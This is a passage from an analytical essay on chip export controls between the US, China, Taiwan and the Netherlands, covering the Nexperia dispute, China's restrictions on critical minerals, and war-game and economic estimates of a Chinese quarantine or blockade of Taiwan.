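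Chinese companies have nevertheless kept producing strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell, and other companies rented restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal too. Their success is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of what Chinese companies could do if the gaps were closed, although people often cite it as proof that the controls failed. The November 2026 rule will be a better test if regulators can find out who is really renting data centers in Malaysia.

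The Chinese government has also limited its companies' access to American chips. In July 2025, soon after the US government allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

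The H200 met similar resistance. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials told agents in January 2026 that the chip was not permitted, although Beijing approved some purchases later that month. Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China.

Beijing may be turning away chips that its own companies want because it wants them to buy from Chinese chipmakers and does not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Lutnick gave Beijing more reason to avoid that dependence in July 2025, when he said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar argument in milder terms in January, when he said that H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

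### Beijing's view

Beijing calls the American controls an attempt to contain China's development and accuses Washington of abusing the idea of national security. It filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Washington replied that the organization cannot rule on matters of national security.

Chinese officials portray Taiwan's restrictions as local politicians serving a foreign power. After the 2025 listing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the ruling party's compliance with American demands would ruin Taiwan's interests. When the wider controls became public, *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who called the chip industry Taipei's "certificate of loyalty" to Washington and warned that Taiwan would become a "hollowed-out island". That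 argument has some force in Taiwan too, where many people worry about how much production TSMC is moving to Arizona. But the export controls are a weak example of hollowing out, since American rules already forbid the sales.

### Taiwan's pressure on South Africa

Taiwan has also tried to use chip exports as leverage in a dispute of its own. South Africa, which has no formal relations with Taiwan, had been pressing it to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips, would need prior approval. It suspended the plan two days later, before it took effect, so the two sides could talk.

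Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said soon afterward that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors but would respond if others harmed its interests (IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026)). The reversal suggests that Taipei is nervous about using this kind of pressure, with good reason. Taiwan depends on foreign customers trusting that its chips will arrive, and threatening to withhold them over an office address gives those customers a reason to find other suppliers.

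### Denial or coercion

Taiwan's threat to South Africa was coercion in Schelling's sense, because it came with a specific demand and Pretoria could end the pressure by leaving the office alone. By contrast, BIS did not offer to lift the American controls of October 2022 in return for a change in Chinese policy, because the aim was to keep the chips out of China. The November 2026 rule has the same aim. According to its text, the restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips.

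The case for calling the controls coercion rests mostly on what happened in 2025. When Washington let H20 sales resume in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the earlier ban as a negotiating chip that American officials had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese magnets. In late September, a new rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Washington suspended that rule for a year in November, while China paused some of its rare-earth restrictions.

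In these bargains, Washington mostly got China to lift restrictions it had imposed in retaliation, so neither side gained much beyond what it had before the dispute. The H200 decision looks even less like coercion, because Trump asked for a share of the revenue rather than a change in Chinese policy.

The timing of the November 2026 rule is harder to interpret. Washington published it in the week of Trump's visit to China, while officials prepared for possible retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). It took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The scandal at Nvidia is enough to explain the hurry. Washington might also have wanted something to concede at the meeting, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left their disputes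 over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The United States could still use the rule as a bargaining tool. The Treasury, which led the 2025 trade talks, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). On balance, the controls still serve mainly to deny China chips, especially Blackwell and newer ones, but Beijing now has good reason to think that some of the controls are negotiable.

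That belief creates problems for Washington. A control that officials may trade away is harder to justify to the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies that lose sales because of it. Such a control may also give Washington little leverage over China, since Beijing has shown it will tell its companies to do without the chips Washington offers.

Washington has been more clearly coercive toward Taiwan. It threatened high tariffs on Taiwanese exports, then cut the rate to 15% in an agreement that included American investments and the export-control commitments Kung mentioned. Taipei has its own reasons to keep AI chips away from the Chinese military, but it was reluctant to copy the American controls in full before its access to the American market was at stake.

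## Chinese restrictions on chips and chip materials

Beijing can also put pressure on chip buyers by blocking exports from China. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China modeled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled goods and restricted companies. Chinese officials began restricting exports of chip minerals in 2023, and in October 2025 they stopped exports of finished chips.

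### How the Nexperia dispute began

Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that switch currents or protect circuits. It ships more than 110 billion of them a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Its 2024 sales were about $2 billion, so the average part costs around two cents. Volkswagen puts roughly 2,000 of them in each vehicle, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, or about $40 worth per car.

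The Chinese electronics group Wingtech agreed to buy Nexperia in 2018. European regulators treated the deal as low-risk because they did not regard simple chips as a security concern, according to SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025). Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe and sent them to China, where workers cut them up, packaged the chips and tested them. More than 70% of its chips passed through China this way, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026). This low-cost packaging work put most of the company's output under Chinese customs law.

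Washington put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025, a new rule on subsidiaries of listed firms extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions but did not affect its ownership or daily production. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) justifies the order by accusing Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money and technology to a foreign entity. Dutch press reports cited by Techzine say he also planned to end wafer production in Europe and lay off 40% of the European staff.

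On October 7 an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's board brought the case, and the Dutch government insists it had no part in the ruling. Karremans also denies acting under American pressure. But Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that removing its chief executive might win it an American exemption, so the US rule probably influenced at least the timing.

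On October 4, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. The ban came three days before the court suspended Zhang, though news reports often describe it as retaliation for his removal. It could have been a response to the Dutch order, the American rule or both.

### The effect on carmakers

The ban was in effect an embargo on one company's chips, whatever their destination. On October 28, Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, 24 days after the ban began, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*. A few days later Volkswagen said it had enough Nexperia chips to last until about November 7. The European carmakers' association warned that some of its members had only a few days' supply.

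These parts are simple, but before switching brands a carmaker has to check that the replacement will survive years of heat and vibration. Parts for airbags or brakes need especially careful testing. Volkswagen found other suppliers in time to keep its lines running, so Tan overstates the problem when he writes that anyone who wants to build a Volvo needs a Nexperia chip. By his account, though, European carmakers had no general workaround until January 2026.

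Honda's losses are the best documented. It expected the shortage to cost it 150 billion yen in operating profit, or about $1 billion, and blamed its reliance on a single supplier for some parts (World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*). SemiMedia reports that Honda also expected to sell about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America. The lost profit comes to roughly $9,000 for each of those vehicles, though the missing parts cost only pennies. Honda cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles at the same time, partly because of weak demand in Asia.

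According to figures in DIGITIMES, the German supplier Bosch reduced or suspended work for about 3,500 of the 7,100 employees at three plants in Germany and Portugal. Nissan also cut production in Japan. The damage was serious, but the general shutdown of European car plants that many people feared in late October did not happen.

### A partial easing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and on November 1 China said it would exempt some Nexperia exports from the ban. Global Trade Alert's *Ministry of Commerce issues export control on unspecified components and sub-assemblies* treats the ban as ending on November 1. But companies still had to qualify for exemptions. The German parts maker Aumovio was the first to announce one, on November 6. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 and called the Chinese measures a show of goodwill.

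By then Nexperia had split in two. Its Chinese managers had told staff to ignore orders from the Netherlands and had begun selling only within China, in yuan. At the end of October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, saying the plant had not paid for them. The Chinese unit called the cutoff "extremely irresponsible". The headquarters also accuses the Chinese managers of misusing company seals and opening unauthorized bank accounts.

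From November on, this quarrel probably prolonged the shortage more than the Chinese ban did. On November 28, nearly four weeks after Beijing began easing its restrictions, Nexperia warned that customers in several industries were about to halt production.

The ban only partly worked as coercion. The Dutch government backed down after 46 days, but Beijing also wanted Wingtech back in charge of Nexperia. Karremans could not offer that because the court had taken control away from Wingtech. In February 2026, the court upheld its measures and ordered a full investigation.

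### Nexperia in late 2026

More than a year after the ban, Nexperia is still divided. According to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials told Wingtech they would prefer to let it keep the Chinese business while outside investors took control of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say Wingtech has misrepresented confidential talks, and they deny that they are now preparing to divide the company.

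On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court allowed the officials to approach investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech says fines for violations could total €300 million. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Wingtech is also seeking up to $8 billion from the Dutch state in arbitration, while Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech for building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

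Each half of Nexperia has found ways to operate without the other. The Chinese unit now gets nearly all its wafers in China and says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site. If that figure is accurate, the unit is shipping a little over half as many chips a month as passed through China before the split. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says that the two sides could still reunite, but that the Dutch side has gained business from customers who want a supply chain independent of China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

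The shortage still affects carmakers to some extent. In November Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" as suppliers moved capacity toward AI data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

### Gallium and germanium

China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its refined germanium. Producers recover both metals as by-products, gallium mostly from refining aluminum ore and germanium from zinc smelting and coal ash. Other countries have the ores, but few companies have installed the extra equipment needed to recover the metals, because the markets are tiny and Chinese prices were low.

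AI processors are made of silicon, so a shortage of gallium would not stop TSMC from making them. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide in the radio chips of phones and in lasers that carry data between servers, and gallium nitride in radar and compact power supplies. Germanium is used mainly in optical fiber and infrared lenses, but chipmakers also mix small amounts of it into silicon to make transistors faster, including in advanced processors. When China announced its first controls in July 2023, TSMC said it expected no direct effect on its production.

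Those controls required a license to export gallium or germanium from August 1, 2023. Chinese customs recorded exports of about five tonnes of gallium products and eight tonnes of germanium products in July, but none in August because officials had not yet issued any licenses. Exports resumed in the autumn at a lower level.

On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Antimony is a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants. The price of germanium in Europe rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 by September 2025. The price of gallium roughly doubled by the end of 2024 and kept rising.

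A fivefold price increase does limited damage because buyers need very little of these metals. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or around 0.01 percent of GDP. American companies use about 19 tonnes of raw gallium a year. Even at $600 a kilogram, that supply would cost only about $11 million, so a government could easily afford a stockpile if it bought one before the ban.

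The ban also did not stop all shipments to the United States. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country produces much antimony, so a large share of these imports probably came from China. Gallium and germanium should be at least as easy to reroute, because their shipments are small and valuable.

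### Rare earths

The 17 metals known as rare earths give Beijing more leverage. China refines over 90% of the world's supply and makes about the same share of the strongest magnets. Chip factories polish wafers with cerium oxide. Yttrium compounds coat the inside of etching machines because they resist the corrosive gases. The precise motors that move wafers and masks use rare-earth magnets, often with some dysprosium or terbium added to keep them strong when hot. A shortage would therefore affect toolmakers and the supply of spare parts before chip output.

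In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. European prices for dysprosium tripled within a month, and yttrium rose more than tenfold over the year. In May, Chinese customs recorded exports of 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74% less than a year earlier. CSIS therefore overstates the cut slightly when it says China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after an American warning about using Huawei's AI chips. The shortage forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago for a week.

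The United States responded by restricting sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The two governments reached a truce in June, and by August China's magnet exports had recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes a month.

On October 9, 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review each application to use the materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips with the most layers. On paper, this gave Beijing a say over the equipment and materials going into every advanced fab, much as American rules give Washington a say over what those fabs sell. China suspended the controls in November, before the main foreign provisions took effect, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them, though tracing a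 few grams of dysprosium through factories in several countries would have been very hard.

China has since used the same method in a dispute over Taiwan. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on the island could draw in Japanese forces. In the first two months, Chinese exports to Japan fell by 43% for controlled products and by 78% for rare earths, according to CSIS.

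### The suspensions of November 2025

After the Busan meeting, China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for about a year, until November 2026. Beijing then extended both suspensions by two months.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force for all countries |
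| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) give the dates. The wider trade truce also expires on January 10. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, called the November 24 extension a pause in restrictions aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". The day after that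 extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, so a further extension is far from certain.

Companies can still buy these materials under license, but Chinese officials learn from each application which company needs which materials. Because the extensions are short, Beijing can also restore the full restrictions in January without taking any action.

### Japan and South Korea, 2019

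An earlier dispute between Japan and South Korea, both American allies, shows how a chip industry can cope with such pressure. In October 2018 South Korea's supreme court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. On July 4, 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed. It cited problems with South Korea's own export controls and denied that it was retaliating.

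The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist for extreme ultraviolet lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japanese exporters had been able to ship repeatedly under one permit, but now they needed a license for each contract, and a decision could take 90 days. In early 2019, Japan supplied about 44% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports and over 90% of its imports of the other two materials.

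Samsung and SK Hynix reported no lost production. They had stocks for perhaps one to three months. Japan approved the first photoresist shipment in early August and some hydrogen fluoride shipments at the end of the month. Samsung also bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium.

Japanese hydrogen fluoride was the material Korean buyers replaced fastest. Screen makers switched to Korean-processed supplies within about four months, and a Korean company began mass-producing very pure hydrogen fluoride gas for chipmakers in June 2020. Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan years later.

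This case is weaker evidence that export restrictions fail than people often claim, because Japan never fully cut off photoresist, the material Korea could least do without. A complete six-month ban might well have stopped production lines.

Japan gained little from the restrictions. Its hydrogen fluoride makers lost customers for good, and Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese goods so thoroughly that Japan's beer exports to the country fell to zero in October 2019. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. He had wanted better relations with Japan anyway, so the controls probably had little to do with his offer.

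### What makes a restriction hurt

In each case, buyers had enough supply until their stocks ran out. They then faced shortages until they found substitutes or the government eased its restrictions, whichever came first. The length of a shortage is roughly the time supply takes to return minus the time stocks last.

| Restricted goods | Sender's share of supply | How long stocks lasted | Time to replace | Effect on production |
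|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia chips, 2025 | Over 70% of the company's output | Three to five weeks | Three to four months | Cuts at Honda, Nissan and Bosch |
| Rare-earth magnets, 2025 | About 90% of world output | About six weeks at the first plants affected | Years | Brief stoppages until licenses arrived |
| Gallium for the United States, 2024–25 | About 98% of raw world output | Unclear | Perhaps months, through other countries | Higher prices, no well-known closures |
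| Hydrogen fluoride for South Korea, 2019 | About 44% of imports | One to three months | Four months to a year | None reported |

Market share alone did not determine how much damage the restrictions did. China has a larger share of the gallium market than of the market for simple chips, yet the Nexperia ban did far more visible damage. Gallium is the same metal whichever country it arrives from, but Nexperia's customers needed particular certified parts and held only a few weeks' supply.

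A restriction loses force as buyers adapt, and the high prices it causes help pay for new suppliers. Holding larger stocks may be the quickest way to adapt. The Volkswagen Group sells about nine million vehicles a year, and a four-month stock of Nexperia parts for all of them would cost about $120 million, much less than Honda lost in one season. A second ban on simple chips would therefore probably hurt carmakers less if they have bought the extra stock.

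Rare earths will remain a problem for longer. After China held back shipments to Japan during a 2010 dispute, the Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. More than a decade later, Japan still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. New refineries take years to build, and China also restricts exports of refining technology.

### Compared with a quarantine

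Restricting exports is much easier to defend legally than stopping another country's ships. World Trade Organization rules forbid most export bans but make exceptions for national security. The organization ruled against Chinese limits on rare-earth exports in 2014, and China dropped its quotas the next year, about three years after the complaint. Since 2019 the organization has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing it. Even a clear violation would be a trade dispute and would not require a naval response.

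Beijing can impose an export ban overnight and without ships, but buyers' stockpiles delay the harm by weeks or months. A quarantine takes longer to prepare but could then cause harm faster, because shipping companies would react to the announcement and Taiwan stores little natural gas.

An export ban is also easier to reverse than a quarantine. Officials can exempt one company at a time, as they did with Aumovio, and back down without admitting it. A collision between coast guard ships could cause deaths that both governments would have to answer for. But trade may not resume after a ban is lifted, as Nexperia's customers discovered when wafer shipments stopped.

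China loses little at first by restricting materials like gallium, because it sells so little of them. It loses more later, when customers switch to more expensive suppliers and stay with them. Wingtech has also suffered, with its shares down more than 70% in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, though its loss of control over Nexperia probably hurt it more than the export ban did. A quarantine would put far more of China's own trade at risk, because Chinese exporters use many of the same shipping lines and sea routes as Taiwan.

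## What a quarantine or blockade would cost and whether it would succeed

Most of the multi-trillion-dollar estimates quoted for Chinese action at sea are for a full blockade of Taiwan, which would stop its chip exports. A quarantine that let chips through would cost everyone far less, but it would also put less pressure on Taipei, so it may be a weak form of coercion.

### The cost of a blockade

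The figure of over $2 trillion comes from *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. The study adds up the business that a blockade would put at risk over a year. The largest part, $1.6 trillion, is revenue that makers of electronics, computers and cars might lose without Taiwanese chips. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion is Chinese trade that would stall because nervous banks would stop financing it.

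This total adds up companies' lost revenue, so it is not a loss of GDP, although people often quote it as one. If a phone maker and its parts supplier both lose sales on the same phone, the total counts part of the loss twice. On the other hand, Rhodium left out sanctions, fighting, and the effects on businesses that merely use equipment with chips in it. Its trade data are also from 2021, and TSMC's sales have more than doubled since then.

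The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, estimated in 2023 that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion in lost GDP in its first year, or 2.8% of world output, with almost 60% of the loss in China and Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported.

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed figures. It updated them in February 2026, in a report that Insurance Journal (2026) republished.

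| GDP lost in the first year | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions | Not given | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full blockade | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| War between the US and China | 40% (assumed) | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, which implies about $5.9 trillion for a blockade. Both estimates assume a crisis that lasts a full year, though Bloomberg's economists expect a real blockade to end much sooner.

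The chip shortage causes most of the damage in the blockade scenario. The model cuts output in line with the lost chip supply, by 60% for advanced electronics and by 30% for cars, appliances and other goods that use older chips. It also includes 50% tariffs between the United States and China, smaller tariffs between China and America's allies, and a financial shock. Actual losses might be smaller if manufacturers save scarce chips for their most profitable products. They might also be larger, because a single missing part can stop a production line and a crash in AI stocks could be bigger than the model allows for.

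Bloomberg's percentages imply a loss of about $1.7 trillion for China, whose economy is worth roughly $19 trillion a year, about $1 trillion for the United States, whose economy is worth roughly $30 trillion, and about $0.1 trillion for Taiwan. Countries outside the dispute would bear more than half of the world's loss. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates almost the same combined loss for China and Taiwan, about $1.6 trillion, but a much smaller one for everybody else. The two estimates differ mainly in how badly factories in places like Japan, South Korea and Germany would be hurt without Taiwanese chips.

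A year of full blockade would cost China about four fifths as much as a year of war, and Beijing might still not control Taiwan at the end of it. That comparison depends on an estimate of war losses that has changed a lot. In January 2024 Bloomberg put China's loss in a war at 16.7%, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The newer estimate assumes that Chinese export controls would keep more chips at home for Chinese factories, which may explain part of the change.

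### The cost of a limited quarantine

Bloomberg's scenario of higher tensions comes closest to a limited quarantine. It includes Chinese attempts to control the waters and airspace around Taiwan "and what moves through them", but also accidental clashes between ships. The loss is roughly $115 billion for China and $220 billion for the world. In the model, Taiwan's trade is only slightly disturbed and American tariffs on China rise to 25%, so much of the cost comes from how other governments respond.

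A quarantine would cost China about one fifteenth as much as a full blockade. China could afford to repeat it at that price, which weakens the common argument that economic self-interest rules out any move against Taiwan's trade.

But the estimate could easily be too low, because investors might treat a quarantine as the start of a war. According to Rhodium, foreigners held over $1 trillion of mainland Chinese stocks and bonds in mid-2022, plus more than $775 billion of Chinese shares listed in the United States. Russia's main stock index had fallen nearly 30% from its peak by the day Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that many of the economic effects of a Taiwan crisis would appear before any fighting.

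Disruption to shipping in the Taiwan Strait is a less convincing reason to expect huge losses, because most of China's trade through it would still arrive, though late or at a higher shipping cost. CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* puts that trade at about $1.4 trillion in imports and exports in 2022. China would have no reason to stop ships bound for its own ports, and nervous captains could sail around the far side of Taiwan.

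### The CSIS war games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 war games, all set in 2028, that Cancian and two colleagues ran for CSIS. It uses "blockade" for any attempt to stop ships reaching Taiwan. The mildest version, which involves only China's coast guard, maritime safety ships and militia, is a quarantine by CSIS's earlier definition.

Every game begins with China declaring an exclusion zone and ordering ships to stop at a Chinese port for inspection before entering the zone. Taiwan refuses. China can then board ships without opening fire, use submarines and mines, attack ships openly at sea, or wage a wider war. The responses range from Taiwan defending only its nearby waters to the United States striking the Chinese mainland.

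In 21 of the games, CSIS staff fixed how far each side could go and played through 20 weeks, one week at a time. They calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how long the cargo kept Taiwan's economy running. In the other five, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States and could escalate as they liked over three to five weeks. Nobody from China took part. The designers declared no winners because they could not know how much hardship Taipei or Beijing would endure before giving in.

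| China's action | Response | Result for Taiwan | Deaths (Taiwan and allies / China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan defends only nearby waters | 13% of merchant ships arrive | None |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights without American forces | 40% of inbound ships sunk | 2,256 / 206 |
| Open attacks on ships at sea | The US escorts convoys | Supplies recover after heavy losses | About 3,700 / 2,700 |
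| Wider war | The US strikes mainland China | Attacks on the power grid cause severe shortages | 20,529 / 13,515 |

The deaths are estimates for the crews of lost ships and aircraft and leave out people killed on land.

The 13% figure comes from a game in which Taiwan and its shippers refuse to cooperate, ships try to slip past Chinese patrols, and nobody uses force to protect them. Late in that game, Taiwan sent seven gas tankers at once. China seized five on the way in and caught the other two as they left. In CSIS's 2024 scenarios, most ships file the forms and sail into port, so the 13% figure doesn't prove that a quarantine would strangle Taiwan.

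In the war games described in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Taiwan could defeat a coast guard operation if its military was free to attack the ships carrying the boarding parties. China then had to add its navy or fail. When China used submarines and mines, Taiwan lost 40% of inbound ships, even when the United States resupplied it with munitions as it has done for Ukraine. American forces made the largest difference, and with their help convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most games. In one of these games, electricity fell to 35% of normal before it recovered, and Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

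The team also calculated that if nothing reached Taiwan, natural gas would run out in about 10 days, and electricity would be down to 73% of its usual level by the third week. Coal would last seven weeks. In the ninth week, electricity would drop to 24% and nearly all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking, though fabs might well be in trouble sooner. Oil would last 20 weeks, and food would start to run out in week 36.

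Two extra weeks of fuel, together with rationing, would delay each stage by about three weeks. But the calculation includes nuclear power, which Taiwan no longer has. In a version with less coal, more gas and no nuclear power, electricity falls to 18% by week 8. Taiwan today is somewhere between the two versions, because it still burns a lot of coal.

Two of the five free-play games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In others, the teams found a way to stop. These results don't imply a 40% chance of war, because five games are very few and the players were told to make the most effective moves they could, not to predict what real governments would do. How the fighting grew is probably more informative than how often it did. Players were reluctant to escalate, but they responded to moves that looked like escalation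 by escalating slightly themselves.

### The argument that a quarantine would work

People who expect a quarantine to succeed usually argue that shipping companies and airlines would obey China's rules because refusing would cost them more. In their view, Taiwan could not stop the inspections without using force, which would make it look like the aggressor, and Washington would hesitate to risk a war over customs requirements. They expect Taipei, isolated and under strain, to make concessions.

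China needs all four of these to happen. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration of how a plan can be likely to fail even when each step looks likely to succeed.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argues in *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that a blockade without an invasion force behind it would damage China's own economy, probably lead to fighting, and free other countries to change their policies on Taiwan's status. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2025) counter in *Conquering Taiwan by Other Means* that American planners pay too much attention to invasion. They think China could paralyze its opponents by combining a quarantine with subversion in Taiwan and nuclear threats against Japan and the United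 States.

### Getting companies to comply

Container lines have good reason to file a form if they would otherwise lose access to Chinese ports. Alperovitch expects insurers and carriers to largely stop serving Taiwan if China declares the surrounding waters off limits.

Beijing would also have a problem if shipping companies stayed away. A quarantine works only if companies are worried enough to file the required paperwork but still feel safe enough to keep sailing. If they stay away, Taiwan suffers the shortages of a blockade, and the world loses Taiwan's chips because they can't be shipped or Taiwan lacks the fuel to make them. China can then hardly go on calling the quarantine routine customs work. Officials in Beijing could try to reassure shippers, but one violent boarding might quickly undo that.

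Cancian and his colleagues recommend that Taiwan and the United States prepare to replace or supplement commercial war insurance for companies that want to keep sailing. Government insurance did little in the Persian Gulf during missile attacks, but it should work better against a coast guard that only threatens to detain ships. It would not protect a shipping line from losing access to Shanghai, which is the bigger threat for many lines.

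Taipei would therefore need ships whose owners have little to lose in China, or ships it can requisition. Only about 38% of the tonnage that Taiwanese companies own is under Taiwan's flag, and under present law the government can probably count only on those ships. Crews are a smaller problem. The CSIS team calculated that paying every sailor a $10,000 bonus per trip would cost $300 million for 20 weekly convoys of 50 ships, which is tiny compared with any estimate of a blockade's cost. Gas tankers are much harder to find. There are few of them, and a buyer could get perhaps one a week on short notice.

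The United States keeps 53 reserve cargo ships that are supposed to be ready to sail within 5 to 20 days. In recent drills, only 24% of them were ready in time, because the ships are old and there are too few sailors.

### Taiwan's options short of shooting

Alperovitch expects Taiwan to respond to a quarantine first by stopping chip shipments to China while still supplying everyone else. Taipei could do this within hours and without ships. Advocates of a quarantine often assume instead that Taiwan must either submit or open fire.

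A chip cutoff would hurt China, though less than he implies. The 9% fall in China's GDP that he cites is Bloomberg's 2024 estimate for a full blockade, and it includes the effects of tariffs and a financial shock. American rules already keep the best AI chips out of China, so a cutoff would mainly damage factories that build phones, computers and cars, many of them for Western brands. Apple would complain to Taipei almost as quickly as Beijing would. A cutoff would also give China a reason to start interfering with chip flights, which a mild quarantine would leave alone.

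Alperovitch also suggests that Taiwan could threaten ships leaving Chinese ports. China's five busiest ports are within range of Taiwan's Ching Tien cruise missile, and the Houthis in Yemen scared most shipping out of the Red Sea with a much smaller arsenal. The threat might help deter a full blockade, but it would be a disaster as a response to customs inspections, because Taiwan would become the side attacking merchant ships and China would have an excuse to strike the island.

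Taiwan's best choice seems to be escorting its own ships close to shore. Chinese crews would then have to ram the ships, shoot at them or let them pass, and it would be much easier to tell who was to blame for any violence. Taiwan has too few coast guard ships to do this at every port for long, and the games suggest that China would bring in its navy if its coast guard failed, though Beijing could then no longer credibly claim to be doing police work.

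### Delay in Washington

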